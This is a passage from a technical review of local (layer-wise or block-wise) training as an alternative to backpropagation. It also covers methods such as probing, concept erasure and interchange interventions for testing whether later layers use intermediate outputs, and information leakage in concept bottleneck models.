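Backpropagation uses each layer's activations (the values it computed in the forward pass), so they have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. If a network has 48 layers with 1 GB of activations each, end-to-end training needs 48 GB to store them. If the network is split into four blocks of 12 layers, each trained by its own loss, the program can run one block, update it and free its memory before starting the next. It then needs at most 12 GB for activations, plus some for the auxiliary network.

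The memory saving can be smaller in practice. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided a 400-million-parameter language model into four blocks, and activation memory fell from 27.7 GB to between 12.4 and 13.4 GB. Each block needed its own output head for a 32,000-token vocabulary, and those heads also take up memory.

Local training also makes it easier to spread a network over several machines. In ordinary training, a layer can't update until all the later layers have run and the gradient has come back through them. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2016) calls this locking. With local losses, the machine that holds the first block can update it and move on to new examples while the next machine is still processing the previous ones.

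Third, some researchers want to find learning rules that a brain could use. The brain doesn't appear to send error signals from one global objective back through all its layers. Most local methods only partly meet this goal, since they still use backpropagation inside each block.

### Five ways to train without a global gradient

**Greedy supervised training** uses the final label as every layer's target. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained one layer together with an auxiliary classifier, froze the layer, and trained the next one on its output. Each step minimises the average classification error

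(1/N) Σ_n ℓ(g_j(h_j(x_n)), y_n)

over the weights of layer j and its classifier g_j. With linear classifiers, an eight-layer network got 58.1% of ImageNet images right, slightly more than AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning in 2012. With two extra convolutional layers in most of the auxiliary classifiers, the 11-layer network VGG-11 reached 67.6%, against 67.9% for end-to-end training. Those extra layers mean that each layer learns partly from how later computation could use its output, so the method is a little less local than it sounds. VGG-11 was also an old design by then. ResNet-152, trained end to end, reached 78.3%.

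**Local error signals** add a second target. Nøkland and Eidnes (2019), in *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*, gave each hidden layer the loss

(1 − β) L_pred + β ‖S(f(H)) − S(Y)‖²

with β = 0.99. L_pred is the usual classification loss. H holds the layer's outputs for a batch of images, f is a small one-layer network, and Y holds the labels. S computes the similarity of every pair of images, so the second term pushes two huskies towards similar features and a husky and a cat towards different ones. On CIFAR-10, their largest network had an error of 3.97% with this loss and 5.02% with backpropagation. Classification loss alone gave 7.37%.

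The evidence that local training beat backpropagation here is limited, because Nøkland and Eidnes chose the architectures and settings to suit the local loss and ran each experiment once. Backpropagation generally reached an equal or lower training error, so the advantage of local training was in generalisation. This advantage was largest on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled images, where the test error was 20.5% with the combined local loss and 33.1% with backpropagation. They had no ImageNet results, and they suggest that local learning might do worse on large datasets, where overfitting is less of a problem.

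**Synthetic gradients** keep the final loss as the goal but replace its gradient with a guess. Jaderberg and colleagues attached a small model M to each layer's output h. It predicts the gradient δ that backpropagation would deliver, and the layer updates immediately using the prediction. M itself learns by minimising

‖M(h) − δ‖²

When every layer has such a model, even δ is an estimate, because it comes from the next layer's synthetic gradient. On CIFAR-10, a three-layer convolutional network had an error of 17.9% with backpropagation and 19.5% with synthetic gradients. Adding a fourth layer lowered the error to 15.7% with backpropagation but left it at 19.5% with synthetic gradients. Giving M the correct label as an extra input lowered the four-layer network's error with synthetic gradients to 16.4%.

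The method did better in recurrent networks, where backpropagation usually stops after a fixed number of time steps and ignores anything later. A synthetic gradient can approximate the gradient from those later steps. In next-character prediction, a network that backpropagated through only eight steps and also learned to predict future synthetic gradients scored 1.33 bits per character, compared with 1.34 for ordinary backpropagation through 40 steps.

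**Greedy InfoMax** needs no labels. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, trained each module to recognise which of several patches comes from nearby in the same image or recording. If z_t is the module's output for one patch and z_{t+k} its output for a patch k steps away, the loss is

L = −Σ_k log [ f_k(z_{t+k}, z_t) / Σ_j f_k(z_j, z_t) ]

averaged over the data. The function f_k scores how well two outputs match, and the sum over j covers the true patch and a number of random ones. A linear classifier trained on the finished features got 81.9% of STL-10 images right, compared with 80.5% when the same kind of loss trained the whole network end to end. The end-to-end figure varied by about three points between runs, so this is a tie. In speech, the local version was slightly worse at identifying phones, the individual sounds (62.5% against 64.9%). Training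 one module at a time cut memory from 7.0 to 2.5 GB, with a small loss of accuracy. The image network had only three modules, however, and *The Price of Locality* (2026) points out that each contained tens of convolutional layers. Most of the backpropagation was still there.

**The forward-forward algorithm**, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, has no backward pass through the network. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the usual version for images, which writes a label into the first few pixels. An image with its correct label is a positive example, and one with a wrong label is a negative example. Each layer computes its "goodness", the sum of its squared activations a_i, and treats

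p = σ(Σ_i a_i² − θ)

as the probability that the example is positive, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and θ is a threshold. With θ = 3, activations of (1, 2, 0) have a goodness of 5 and p = 0.88. Activations of (1, 0.5, 0) have a goodness of 1.25 and p = 0.15. To classify a new image, the program tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

*Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the algorithm rescales the activations to a fixed length before passing them on, because the next layer could otherwise reduce its own loss just by measuring the length of the incoming vector.

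In *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025), forward-forward came within 0.01 to 1.10 percentage points of backpropagation on the simple fully connected networks it was designed for. But it took four to seven times as long and used about as much memory, so the practical case for it looks weak. A related method, CaFo, was within 0.4 points of backpropagation on MNIST-scale images but 18.8 points behind on CIFAR-10.

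### Why early blocks lose useful information

Greedy training gets worse as the number of blocks grows. *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2021) split a 32-layer residual network into equal blocks and trained each to predict the CIFAR-10 label with a linear classifier. The error was 7.4% with end-to-end training, 10.3% with two blocks and 24.6% with 16 blocks.

Wang and colleagues then trained new linear classifiers on the features at every layer. The early features separated the classes much better in the greedy networks than in the end-to-end one, but the greedy networks' later features were barely better than their early ones. The end-to-end network's features kept improving from layer to layer until they overtook the others. So a hidden layer can predict accurately without being a good basis for the layers above it.

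To find out why, they estimated how much information the features h at each layer keep about the image x, written I(h;x), and about the label y, written I(h;y). They estimated I(h;x) by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from h, and I(h;y) by training a new convolutional network to classify from h. In the end-to-end network, I(h;x) fell gradually while I(h;y) stayed level, so the network was discarding only what the task didn't need. In the greedy networks, both fell within the first few blocks. Later blocks can't recover the lost information because their only input is the features from earlier blocks.

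A sensible local loss can cause this. Suppose the label is the XOR of two features, a and b, and a third feature, c, matches the label 80% of the time. If the first block's classifier can only add up evidence from separate features, it can't use a and b, so its loss does not reward the block for keeping them. If the block passes on only c, its output carries 0.28 bits of information about the label instead of 1, and no later block can exceed 80% accuracy. In end-to-end training, the gradient from a later layer that could compute the XOR would reward keeping a and b.

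The estimates don't fully prove this account, because a classifier may do badly on h even when the information is still there in a form that is hard for it to extract. For the later blocks, that would have much the same effect as losing the information.

The remedy of Wang and colleagues, called InfoPro, asks each block to preserve the image as well as predict the label:

L = λ₁ × (reconstruction error) + λ₂ × (classification loss)

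A small decoder tries to reconstruct the image from the block's output, and the reconstruction loss penalizes the block for discarding detail. A second version replaces the classification loss with a contrastive one, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label. The table shows CIFAR-10 error rates. The third column gives results for decoupled greedy learning, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues ran with the same auxiliary classifiers as InfoPro but without reconstruction.

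| Blocks | Linear classifiers | Larger classifiers | InfoPro | InfoPro, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 14.2% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 12.8% |

With 16 blocks, InfoPro roughly halved the error, but about 70% of that improvement came from the larger classifiers alone. This fits the explanation, since training pushes a block to keep more features when its classifier can use more of them. Reconstruction helped at every number of blocks, but 16 blocks remained more than five points behind end-to-end training.

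The ImageNet experiments with InfoPro used only two blocks. A 152-layer network had an error of 21.45% with InfoPro and 21.60% with end-to-end training, and InfoPro reduced memory from 26.3 to 15.5 GB per processor. Gradient checkpointing is another way to save memory, which discards activations and recomputes them when they are needed for the gradient. On CIFAR-10, it saved 58% of the memory of a 110-layer network without changing the result, but training took 27.5% longer. InfoPro with four blocks saved 63% and took 13% longer, but its error was 6.9%, compared with 6.5% for end-to-end training.

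### Blocks that learn without labels, and blocks that remove noise

If predicting the label makes early blocks too selective, a target that doesn't use the label might do less damage. *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale* (Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) trained the four main blocks of a ResNet-50 separately on ImageNet. Its loss, Barlow Twins, rewards a block for giving similar features to two altered versions of the same image and penalizes features that duplicate each other. A linear classifier on the trained network's features reached 70.48% accuracy, compared with 71.57% after end-to-end training with the same loss.

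Wider layers also help. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with this loss, one layer at a time. Making a four-layer network 32 times as wide raised its accuracy by 14.8 points with greedy training and by 8.0 points with end-to-end training. The greedy network ended up more accurate, partly because the end-to-end network got worse late in training. In one run, the end-to-end network peaked at 77.4% and finished at 75.4%, while the greedy network peaked at 78.3% and stayed near there. Wider layers have more room for features that aren't useful yet, which would explain the result, but Mansur and Zylberberg didn't measure how much information each layer kept.

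Two methods from 2025 borrow from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Each block learns one part of the noise removal. Training adds noise to the correct answer and asks the block to recover the clean version:

L_k = w(s) ‖D_k(y + sε, x) − y‖²

Here y is the answer as a vector, ε is random noise, s is a noise level from the range assigned to block k, w(s) is a weight and D_k(…) is the block's output. At run time, the first block starts from pure noise and each later block removes more noise from the result.

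As in teacher forcing, the program can make a block's training input directly from the correct answer, without running the earlier blocks. *NoProp* (2025) does this, so its training doesn't need a full forward pass. Each block also receives the original image, so later blocks can still use information that an early block discards. *NoProp* clearly outperformed earlier methods without backpropagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though all three datasets contain only small images. *DiffusionBlocks* (2025) applies the idea to a wider range of networks, including image classifiers and language models, and reports performance competitive with end-to-end training while computing gradients for one block at a time.

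### How large the gap is now

On ImageNet, local training matches end-to-end training when the network is split into two large blocks, and is about one point behind with four self-supervised blocks. The gap is wider for systems with more restricted training. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) describes one that learns its features with no labels and no gradients between layers. It was 5.7 points behind a convolutional network of the same size on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 points behind on CIFAR-100. Letting gradients reach the features gained 3.3 and 4.2 points, so locality accounts for only part of the difference.

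For language models, the best measurements come from Moon and colleagues, who trained each block to predict the next token. The table shows the losses of their best design, converted to perplexity (lower is better).

| Parameters | End to end | Two blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 16.0 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| 400 million | 11.2 | 11.5 | 11.9 |

From the smaller model to the larger, the relative gap shrank from 7.7% to 6.4% with four blocks but grew from 1.7% to 2.7% with two. Two model sizes and one run per design are too few to predict the gap in a model a thousand times larger.

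The pattern Wang and colleagues found in image classifiers also appeared here. The first of four blocks predicted the next token almost as well as the whole network, and the blocks above it added little. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia". Training the first block to predict the token after next as well reduced the gap, probably because it made the block keep information that later blocks could use. Training the second and third blocks to do the same made the final model worse than using next-token prediction alone.

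They also added a contrastive loss like the one in Greedy InfoMax to a two-block model, and the gap in loss grew from 0.028 to 0.154 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The block could satisfy the contrastive loss by identifying a token's position and source document, much as BERT could do next-sentence prediction by detecting a change of topic.

The models in these comparisons were trained on the same amount of text, but not with the same amount of computation. The auxiliary heads in the best four-block design added 48% to the training computation of the 400-million-parameter model and 97% to that of the smaller one. An end-to-end model could use that extra computation for more text or more layers, so the gap would probably be larger if all models used equal computation.

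## How can one tell whether later layers use an intermediate output?

To judge whether a speech translator's transcript is faithful, researchers have to keep three questions apart:

- Can a classifier decode its content from the hidden state?
- Do the later layers use that content?
- Is it all that they use?

An accurate transcript shows that a speech translator's hidden state contains the words, but not that the translation layers use them. Suppose the hidden state has two halves. A side head reads the first half and always produces the correct transcript, while the translation layers read only the second half. Removing the side head or setting the first half to zero then changes no translation. If the translation layers read both halves, they may use the words and also anything else in the second half, such as intonation. Real hidden states rarely divide this neatly, so researchers have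 to run experiments to find out what the later layers use.

### Probing

In a probing experiment, researchers freeze a network and train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property from the network's hidden states. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its limits in *Probing Classifiers*. A side head is much like a probe, except that its loss also changes the network.

A network can encode a property that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still told past from present in new sentences with 83% accuracy, the same as in a network trained on equally many ordinary examples. Much of this information came from the pretrained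 word vectors the networks started with. In a separate test, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82% to 61%, and guessing would give 50%.

Low probe accuracy doesn't rule out use by later layers, either. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects. They copied the hidden state of a patch from one image into the same place while the model processed another image, and checked whether the answer changed. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's state didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, where probes did worse, copying an object's state from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two, even though both images contained that object.

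A transcript can also become decodable without any transcription loss. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models trained on sequences that switch between speech and text. They applied each model's own output head to its hidden layers, a method called the logit lens. In one model, the word being spoken was among the ten most likely tokens at some layer for 49% of words. The figure was 4% for a model trained on speech and text without mixing them in one sequence. Models with more decodable words also tended to complete spoken facts better, but this correlation doesn't show that the models used the words.

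### Editing the intermediate output or removing the other routes

If later layers receive the transcript, researchers can **replace it with the true one**. If the final output improves, those layers respond to the transcript, as in the self-conditioned recognisers of Komatsu and colleagues. If it doesn't improve, the later layers may ignore the transcript, they may already get the right word from the hidden state, or the mistakes may not matter for the output. The replacement also changes nothing in examples where the transcript was already right.

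**Corrupting the transcript** works on every example, and in *Listening or Reading?* it showed that the translation usually followed the altered words. However, a corrupted transcript contradicts the audio, and such contradictions may be rare in training, so a drop in quality could partly be a reaction to the mismatch. A change in the output that specifically reflects the new word is more informative than a drop in quality.

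Neither edit shows whether the later layers use only the transcript. To test this, researchers can **delete the side channel** and run the later layers on the transcript alone. If the output stays the same, the transcript is sufficient for those examples. But the network may not normally rely on it, because the audio can also be sufficient on its own. If the output gets worse, the side channel may have carried useful information, or the later layers may fail because their usual input is missing.

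### Erasing a concept from the hidden state

With a side head, later layers never receive the prediction, so researchers have to edit the hidden state. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict a property, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measure how much the main task suffers. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. As a second control, they give the network the correct labels for the erased property, retrain its last layer, and check whether performance recovers.

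BERT predicted words that were visible in its input with 94% accuracy. A probe could detect the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 90%.

Such results depend heavily on the eraser. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with labels for each word's grammatical role. The original eraser lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but the same number of random deletions lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used the labels. A more precise eraser, LEACE, lowered accuracy to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for its random control. BERT seems to use this information, but much less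 than the drop to 8.7% suggests.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. The method makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states x as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

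Making the class averages equal can leave information behind. Suppose one hidden number is 0 for every noun, and −1 or +1 equally often for verbs. Both classes average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from it, but squaring the number separates them perfectly. Later layers are nonlinear and might do something similar. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erasers against nonlinear classifiers. If a network still works after linear erasure, it may still be using the concept.

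Erasure can also produce hidden states unlike any the network has processed. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared erasing a property with switching its value, for example from singular to plural. They scored each intervention on completeness (how fully it changed the property) and selectivity (how well it left another property alone). In BERT's last layer, the original eraser scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, while a method that used the same kind of classifiers to switch the value scored 1.00 and 0.72. The researchers suggest that erasure does worse because no real sentence corresponds to its result. For example, no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number.

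An intervention that has no effect also needs a positive control, a case where it ought to work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to push a language model's hidden states towards a different answer. The push changed none of 400 answers even at the position where the model gives its answer, so its failure elsewhere couldn't show that the model ignored the information.

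### Swapping values, and training a network to pass the test

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two real inputs, the base and the source, and copy an intermediate value from the source run into the base run. The output should then change as if only the named quantity had changed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It computes

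h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs, and h₁ looks like a representation of x₁. Now take the base (1, 1) and copy in h₁ from the source (1, 0). Since x₁ is 1 in both, the answer should remain "true". But h₁ falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the sum falls from 1.05 to 1.00, and the network answers "false". The small contribution of x₂ to h₁ is a case of leakage, and it affects the answer. Over all swaps of h₁ and h₂, the network gives the expected answer in 26 of 32 cases.

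Swapping can also expose a side channel. If information about the base's original value reaches the output by another route, the output may not change as it should.

Geiger and colleagues turn the test into a loss, which they call **interchange intervention training**:

L = Σ ℓ(N(b; h ← h(s)), C(b; v ← v(s)))

The sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. N is the network, with its hidden value h copied from the source run. C is a simple program that computes the correct output from the named quantity v, which also comes from the source. A side-head loss only requires h to predict v, whereas this loss requires h to affect the output as v does in the program. If the loss is zero for all pairs, every swap in the network has the same effect as in the program. In the example above, one training step brought the number of correct swaps to 32. A trace of x₂ remained in h₁, but it was too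 small to change any answer.

They then used images of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The program's named quantities were the four digits, and each corresponded to one quarter of an early layer in an image classifier. The test images had digits in positions where they never appeared during training.

| Training method | Correct answers, training images | Correct answers, test images | Correct swaps, training images | Correct swaps, test images |
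|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| With side heads for the digits | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| With extra images made by moving digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| With interchange interventions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| With interchange interventions and side heads | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

The side heads hardly changed how the network used the digits. Much of the advantage of interchange training on test images came from copying hidden values between different positions. With interchange training but without this copying, the network got 0.1% of test answers right. Simply moving digits around in the images produced most of the same improvement.

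On a task about relations between sentences, however, training on extra examples produced perfect answers but very few correct swaps. The network had apparently found a different way to solve the task. Interchange training achieved nearly 100% on both measures when applied to BERT's sixth or later layers. In a navigation task, though, side heads raised the share of correct swaps for unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape from 44% to 68%, close to the 71% from interchange training.

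Interchange training requires a program that gives the right output after any swap. If a translation should depend only on the transcript, this is easy, because swapping in another input's whole transcript should produce that input's translation. If intonation should matter too, someone has to decide how to translate one speaker's words with another speaker's intonation. A later paper, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), applies the method to predicting glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes.

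### Do speech language models use an internal transcript?

Jayadev Billa combined several of these tests in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. Ultravox answers questions about audio without having to write a transcript. In its matching cascade, Whisper passes a transcript to Llama-3.1-8B, the language model that Ultravox contains. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

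where p_o is how often the two systems agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.93 for sorting news into four topics and 0.75 for judging whether a text was positive or negative. If all labels are equally common, these values mean that the systems agreed on about 95% and 88% of items.

One would expect high agreement if Ultravox worked from an internal transcript, but the agreement doesn't establish that it does. The words alone are usually enough to complete these tasks, and both systems interpret them with the same language model. When both chose a wrong topic, the transcription was correct in 81% of cases, so most of these errors came from the shared language model. Agreement also depends on which cascade is used for comparison. On common-sense questions, Ultravox's kappa was 0.78 with the matched cascade and 0.65 with one built on a different language model.

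Billa next used the logit lens to turn Ultravox's hidden states at layer 31 into text, and gave it to a second copy of Llama. Only about a third of the decoded tokens appeared in the true transcript. For topics, the second copy still agreed with Ultravox slightly better than the Whisper cascade did, with a kappa of 0.94. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" can identify a topic. For sentiment, kappa was only 0.14, and the second copy was right 51% of the time, compared with 84% for Ultravox.

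This experiment resembles deleting the side channel, because the second copy receives only the text. The topic result shows that the decoded text was sufficient, but not that Ultravox used it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so at most one or two more layers could have read these hidden states. The sentiment result doesn't show that Ultravox lacks a good internal transcript, because the logit lens may have recovered only part of it.

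To get direct evidence of use, Billa applied LEACE to nine layers at once on every pass through the model, including those that generated the answer. Billa trained the main eraser on labels for the first word of each recording, and another to remove the characters spoken in each frame. The table shows Ultravox's accuracy.

| Erased information | Topics (4 options) | Sentiment (2 options) | Common sense (5 options) |
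|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% |
| 159 random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% |
| First words (159 directions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Characters in each frame | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% |

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* concludes that the model needs its internal text to do these tasks. But a model that had lost only that text could still get about 25% of topics and 50% of sentiments right by guessing. Accuracy near zero suggests that the erasure also broke the model's ability to give a valid answer. The directions that identify spoken words may also help the model read its instructions or write an answer such as "positive". Erasing random directions doesn't control for this, because they may have little to do with words of any kind.

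The results for characters support the same conclusion. Topics needed the fewest correct words in the previous experiment, so a damaged transcript should have reduced topic accuracy the least. Instead, topic accuracy fell to 9%, well below chance, while sentiment accuracy stayed above chance. A better control would be to give the model a written transcript and run the same erasure. If the model still failed, the original experiment would be weak evidence about how it uses audio. Erasing only at the audio positions would also help.

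Ultravox and similar models may carry information besides words without using it. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) found that a probe could identify the speaker from Ultravox's last layer at 22 times the chance rate. In Qwen2-Audio, another speech language model, Billa removed five directions in which the audio input varied strongly but text hardly did. These directions accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the audio input, yet removing them slightly lowered the model's loss. Removing five directions shared with text, which accounted for 1.8% of the variation, raised the loss by 1.0%.

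A suitable loss can teach a model to use this unused information. When Billa trained a model on an objective related to emotion, its accuracy at recognising emotions rose from 17.3% to 61.8%. Probe accuracy rose by only 7.5%, which suggests that the training mainly taught the model to use information it already had.

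## When does an intermediate output carry more information than it shows?

Even in a strict bottleneck, the intermediate output may carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers have studied this leakage most closely in concept bottleneck models, which predict the final label from named concepts alone.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models on two tasks. One was to name the species in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. An encoder g turns the image x into one score per concept, and a predictor f turns the scores into the answer, f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues compared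 three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the predictor learns from the correct concept labels. The predictor receives the encoder's scores only at test time.
- **Sequential:** the encoder learns in the same way, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores.
- **Joint:** both learn together from the loss on the final label plus λ times the losses on the concepts.

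The table shows their errors and those of two networks without a bottleneck. The knee error is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

| Training | Knee error | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Final labels only | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (with a probe) |
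| Concepts as side heads | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees and reduced it by a few points on birds. It also lets a person change a predicted concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray, they can correct the bone spur value, and the predictor computes a new grade. The network with side heads made the fewest mistakes on birds but doesn't allow this, because no later part of the network uses its concept predictions.

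Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much corrections help on the bird photographs. A model that passes on only yes-or-no concepts named 67.3% of the birds correctly without corrections, and 76.8% after receiving the true values of the five concepts it was least sure of. Park's own model also revises its other concept predictions after each correction, and its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 96.9%. Corrections help more here than they would in the field because Koh and colleagues had replaced the noisy labels of individual birds with the majority label for each species. Every species therefore has a fixed list of concepts, so a few true values narrow down the species considerably.

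### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Let C be the correct label for a concept, Ĉ the value that the model passes on, and Y the final label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage. In **task leakage**, the value carries more information about the final label than the concept's own label does:

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

In **inter-concept leakage**, the value for concept i carries more information about some other concept j than the label for i does:

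I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)

Take an invented data set with equal numbers of zebras and tigers. All of them are striped, so the label "striped" is always 1 and carries 0 bits about the species. Suppose the encoder gives every zebra a score of 0.9 and every tiger a score of 0.7. Half the cases combine 0.9 with "zebra", the other half combine 0.7 with "tiger", and the formula for mutual information gives

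I(Ĉ;Y) = 2 × ½ log₂ [½ / (½ × ½)] = 1 bit

The score for "striped" therefore identifies the species perfectly. If a second concept, "orange", applies only to tigers, the same score also carries 1 bit of information about "orange".

A user would not notice this, because both scores mean "striped" and the concept accuracy is 100%. The concept loss does little to prevent it. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the score, it averages 0.23 here, but scores of 0.99 and 0.97 would lower it to 0.02 and still carry the full bit. A correction could even make the predictions worse, because a user who confirms the stripes sets the score to 1 for both animals, and the predictor can then only guess the species.

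Joint training encourages this kind of leakage because the loss on the species rewards the encoder for keeping the two scores apart. In sequential training the encoder gets no such reward, but the predictor can still exploit any gap that happens to exist. In independent training the predictor learns only from correct labels, so it never learns to interpret a score such as 0.7.

### Evidence of leakage

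*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) compared knee-grading models trained with only one concept each to a predictor that received the correct label for that concept. A score that contains only the concept shouldn't predict the grade clearly better than the correct label does. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error was 0.69 with the correct label, 0.68 with independent training and 0.64 with sequential training, but only 0.47 with joint training. A jointly trained model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single "concept" score could carry most of the model's information about the grade.

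Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction. Even with independent training, the maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and those for leg colour missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, because they suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. The labels could also explain the maps. If every bird of a species has the same concept labels, any body part that identifies the species also predicts leg colour.

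Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. The correct answer was always no, so the labels carried no information. A second network, given only the encoder's two scores, then told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it reflects how much a seven or a nine looks like a four.

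Their next concepts had no meaning. Each was a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values, and its label recorded which side an image fell on. The predicted scores for 100 of these concepts could be used to tell odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for yes-or-no values of the same concepts. A network that received the pixels reached 99%.

Mahinpei and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that even hard labels can leak. By the definitions above it isn't strictly leakage, because the information is in the labels themselves. A hundred yes-or-no answers about where an image lies describe it fairly well. But this means that high accuracy through a bottleneck is no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest, or that they mean anything at all.

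In November 2026, Park retrained several models after giving each training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image. The labels then had the same statistics as before but no connection to the image or its class, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should fall to chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. A standard model with yes-or-no concepts and Park's own model both scored 1.0%, while a model with randomly sampled, correlated concepts scored 5.0%.

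A label-free concept bottleneck model scored 65.3% with the wrong concept labels, about the same as with the right ones. Such a model normally gets its concept labels from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and its predictor receives hundreds of continuous values computed from a pretrained image encoder. The predictor could apparently recover the class from these values regardless of which concepts they were meant to represent. Replacing 50 of the values with the true concept values also lowered the model's accuracy, from 64.8% to 61.2%, while the accuracy of the standard model, which uses yes-or-no concepts, rose from 62.0% to 64.0%.

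Information can also hide in an output that people can look at. Chu and Zhmoginov (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a method that learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns the map back into a photograph. Training demands that the map look realistic and that the round trip recover the original, so it penalises

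‖G(F(x)) − x‖

along with the same error in the other direction. A map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so the two demands conflict. F learned to satisfy both by hiding the missing detail in the map, as a fine-grained pattern almost too faint to see, from which G reconstructed the photograph.

The map was a strict bottleneck, and it looked right. But an image has plenty of room for a hidden pattern. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, so either changing each value by a single step or leaving it alone could encode up to 196,608 bits.

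### Sufficient but not minimal

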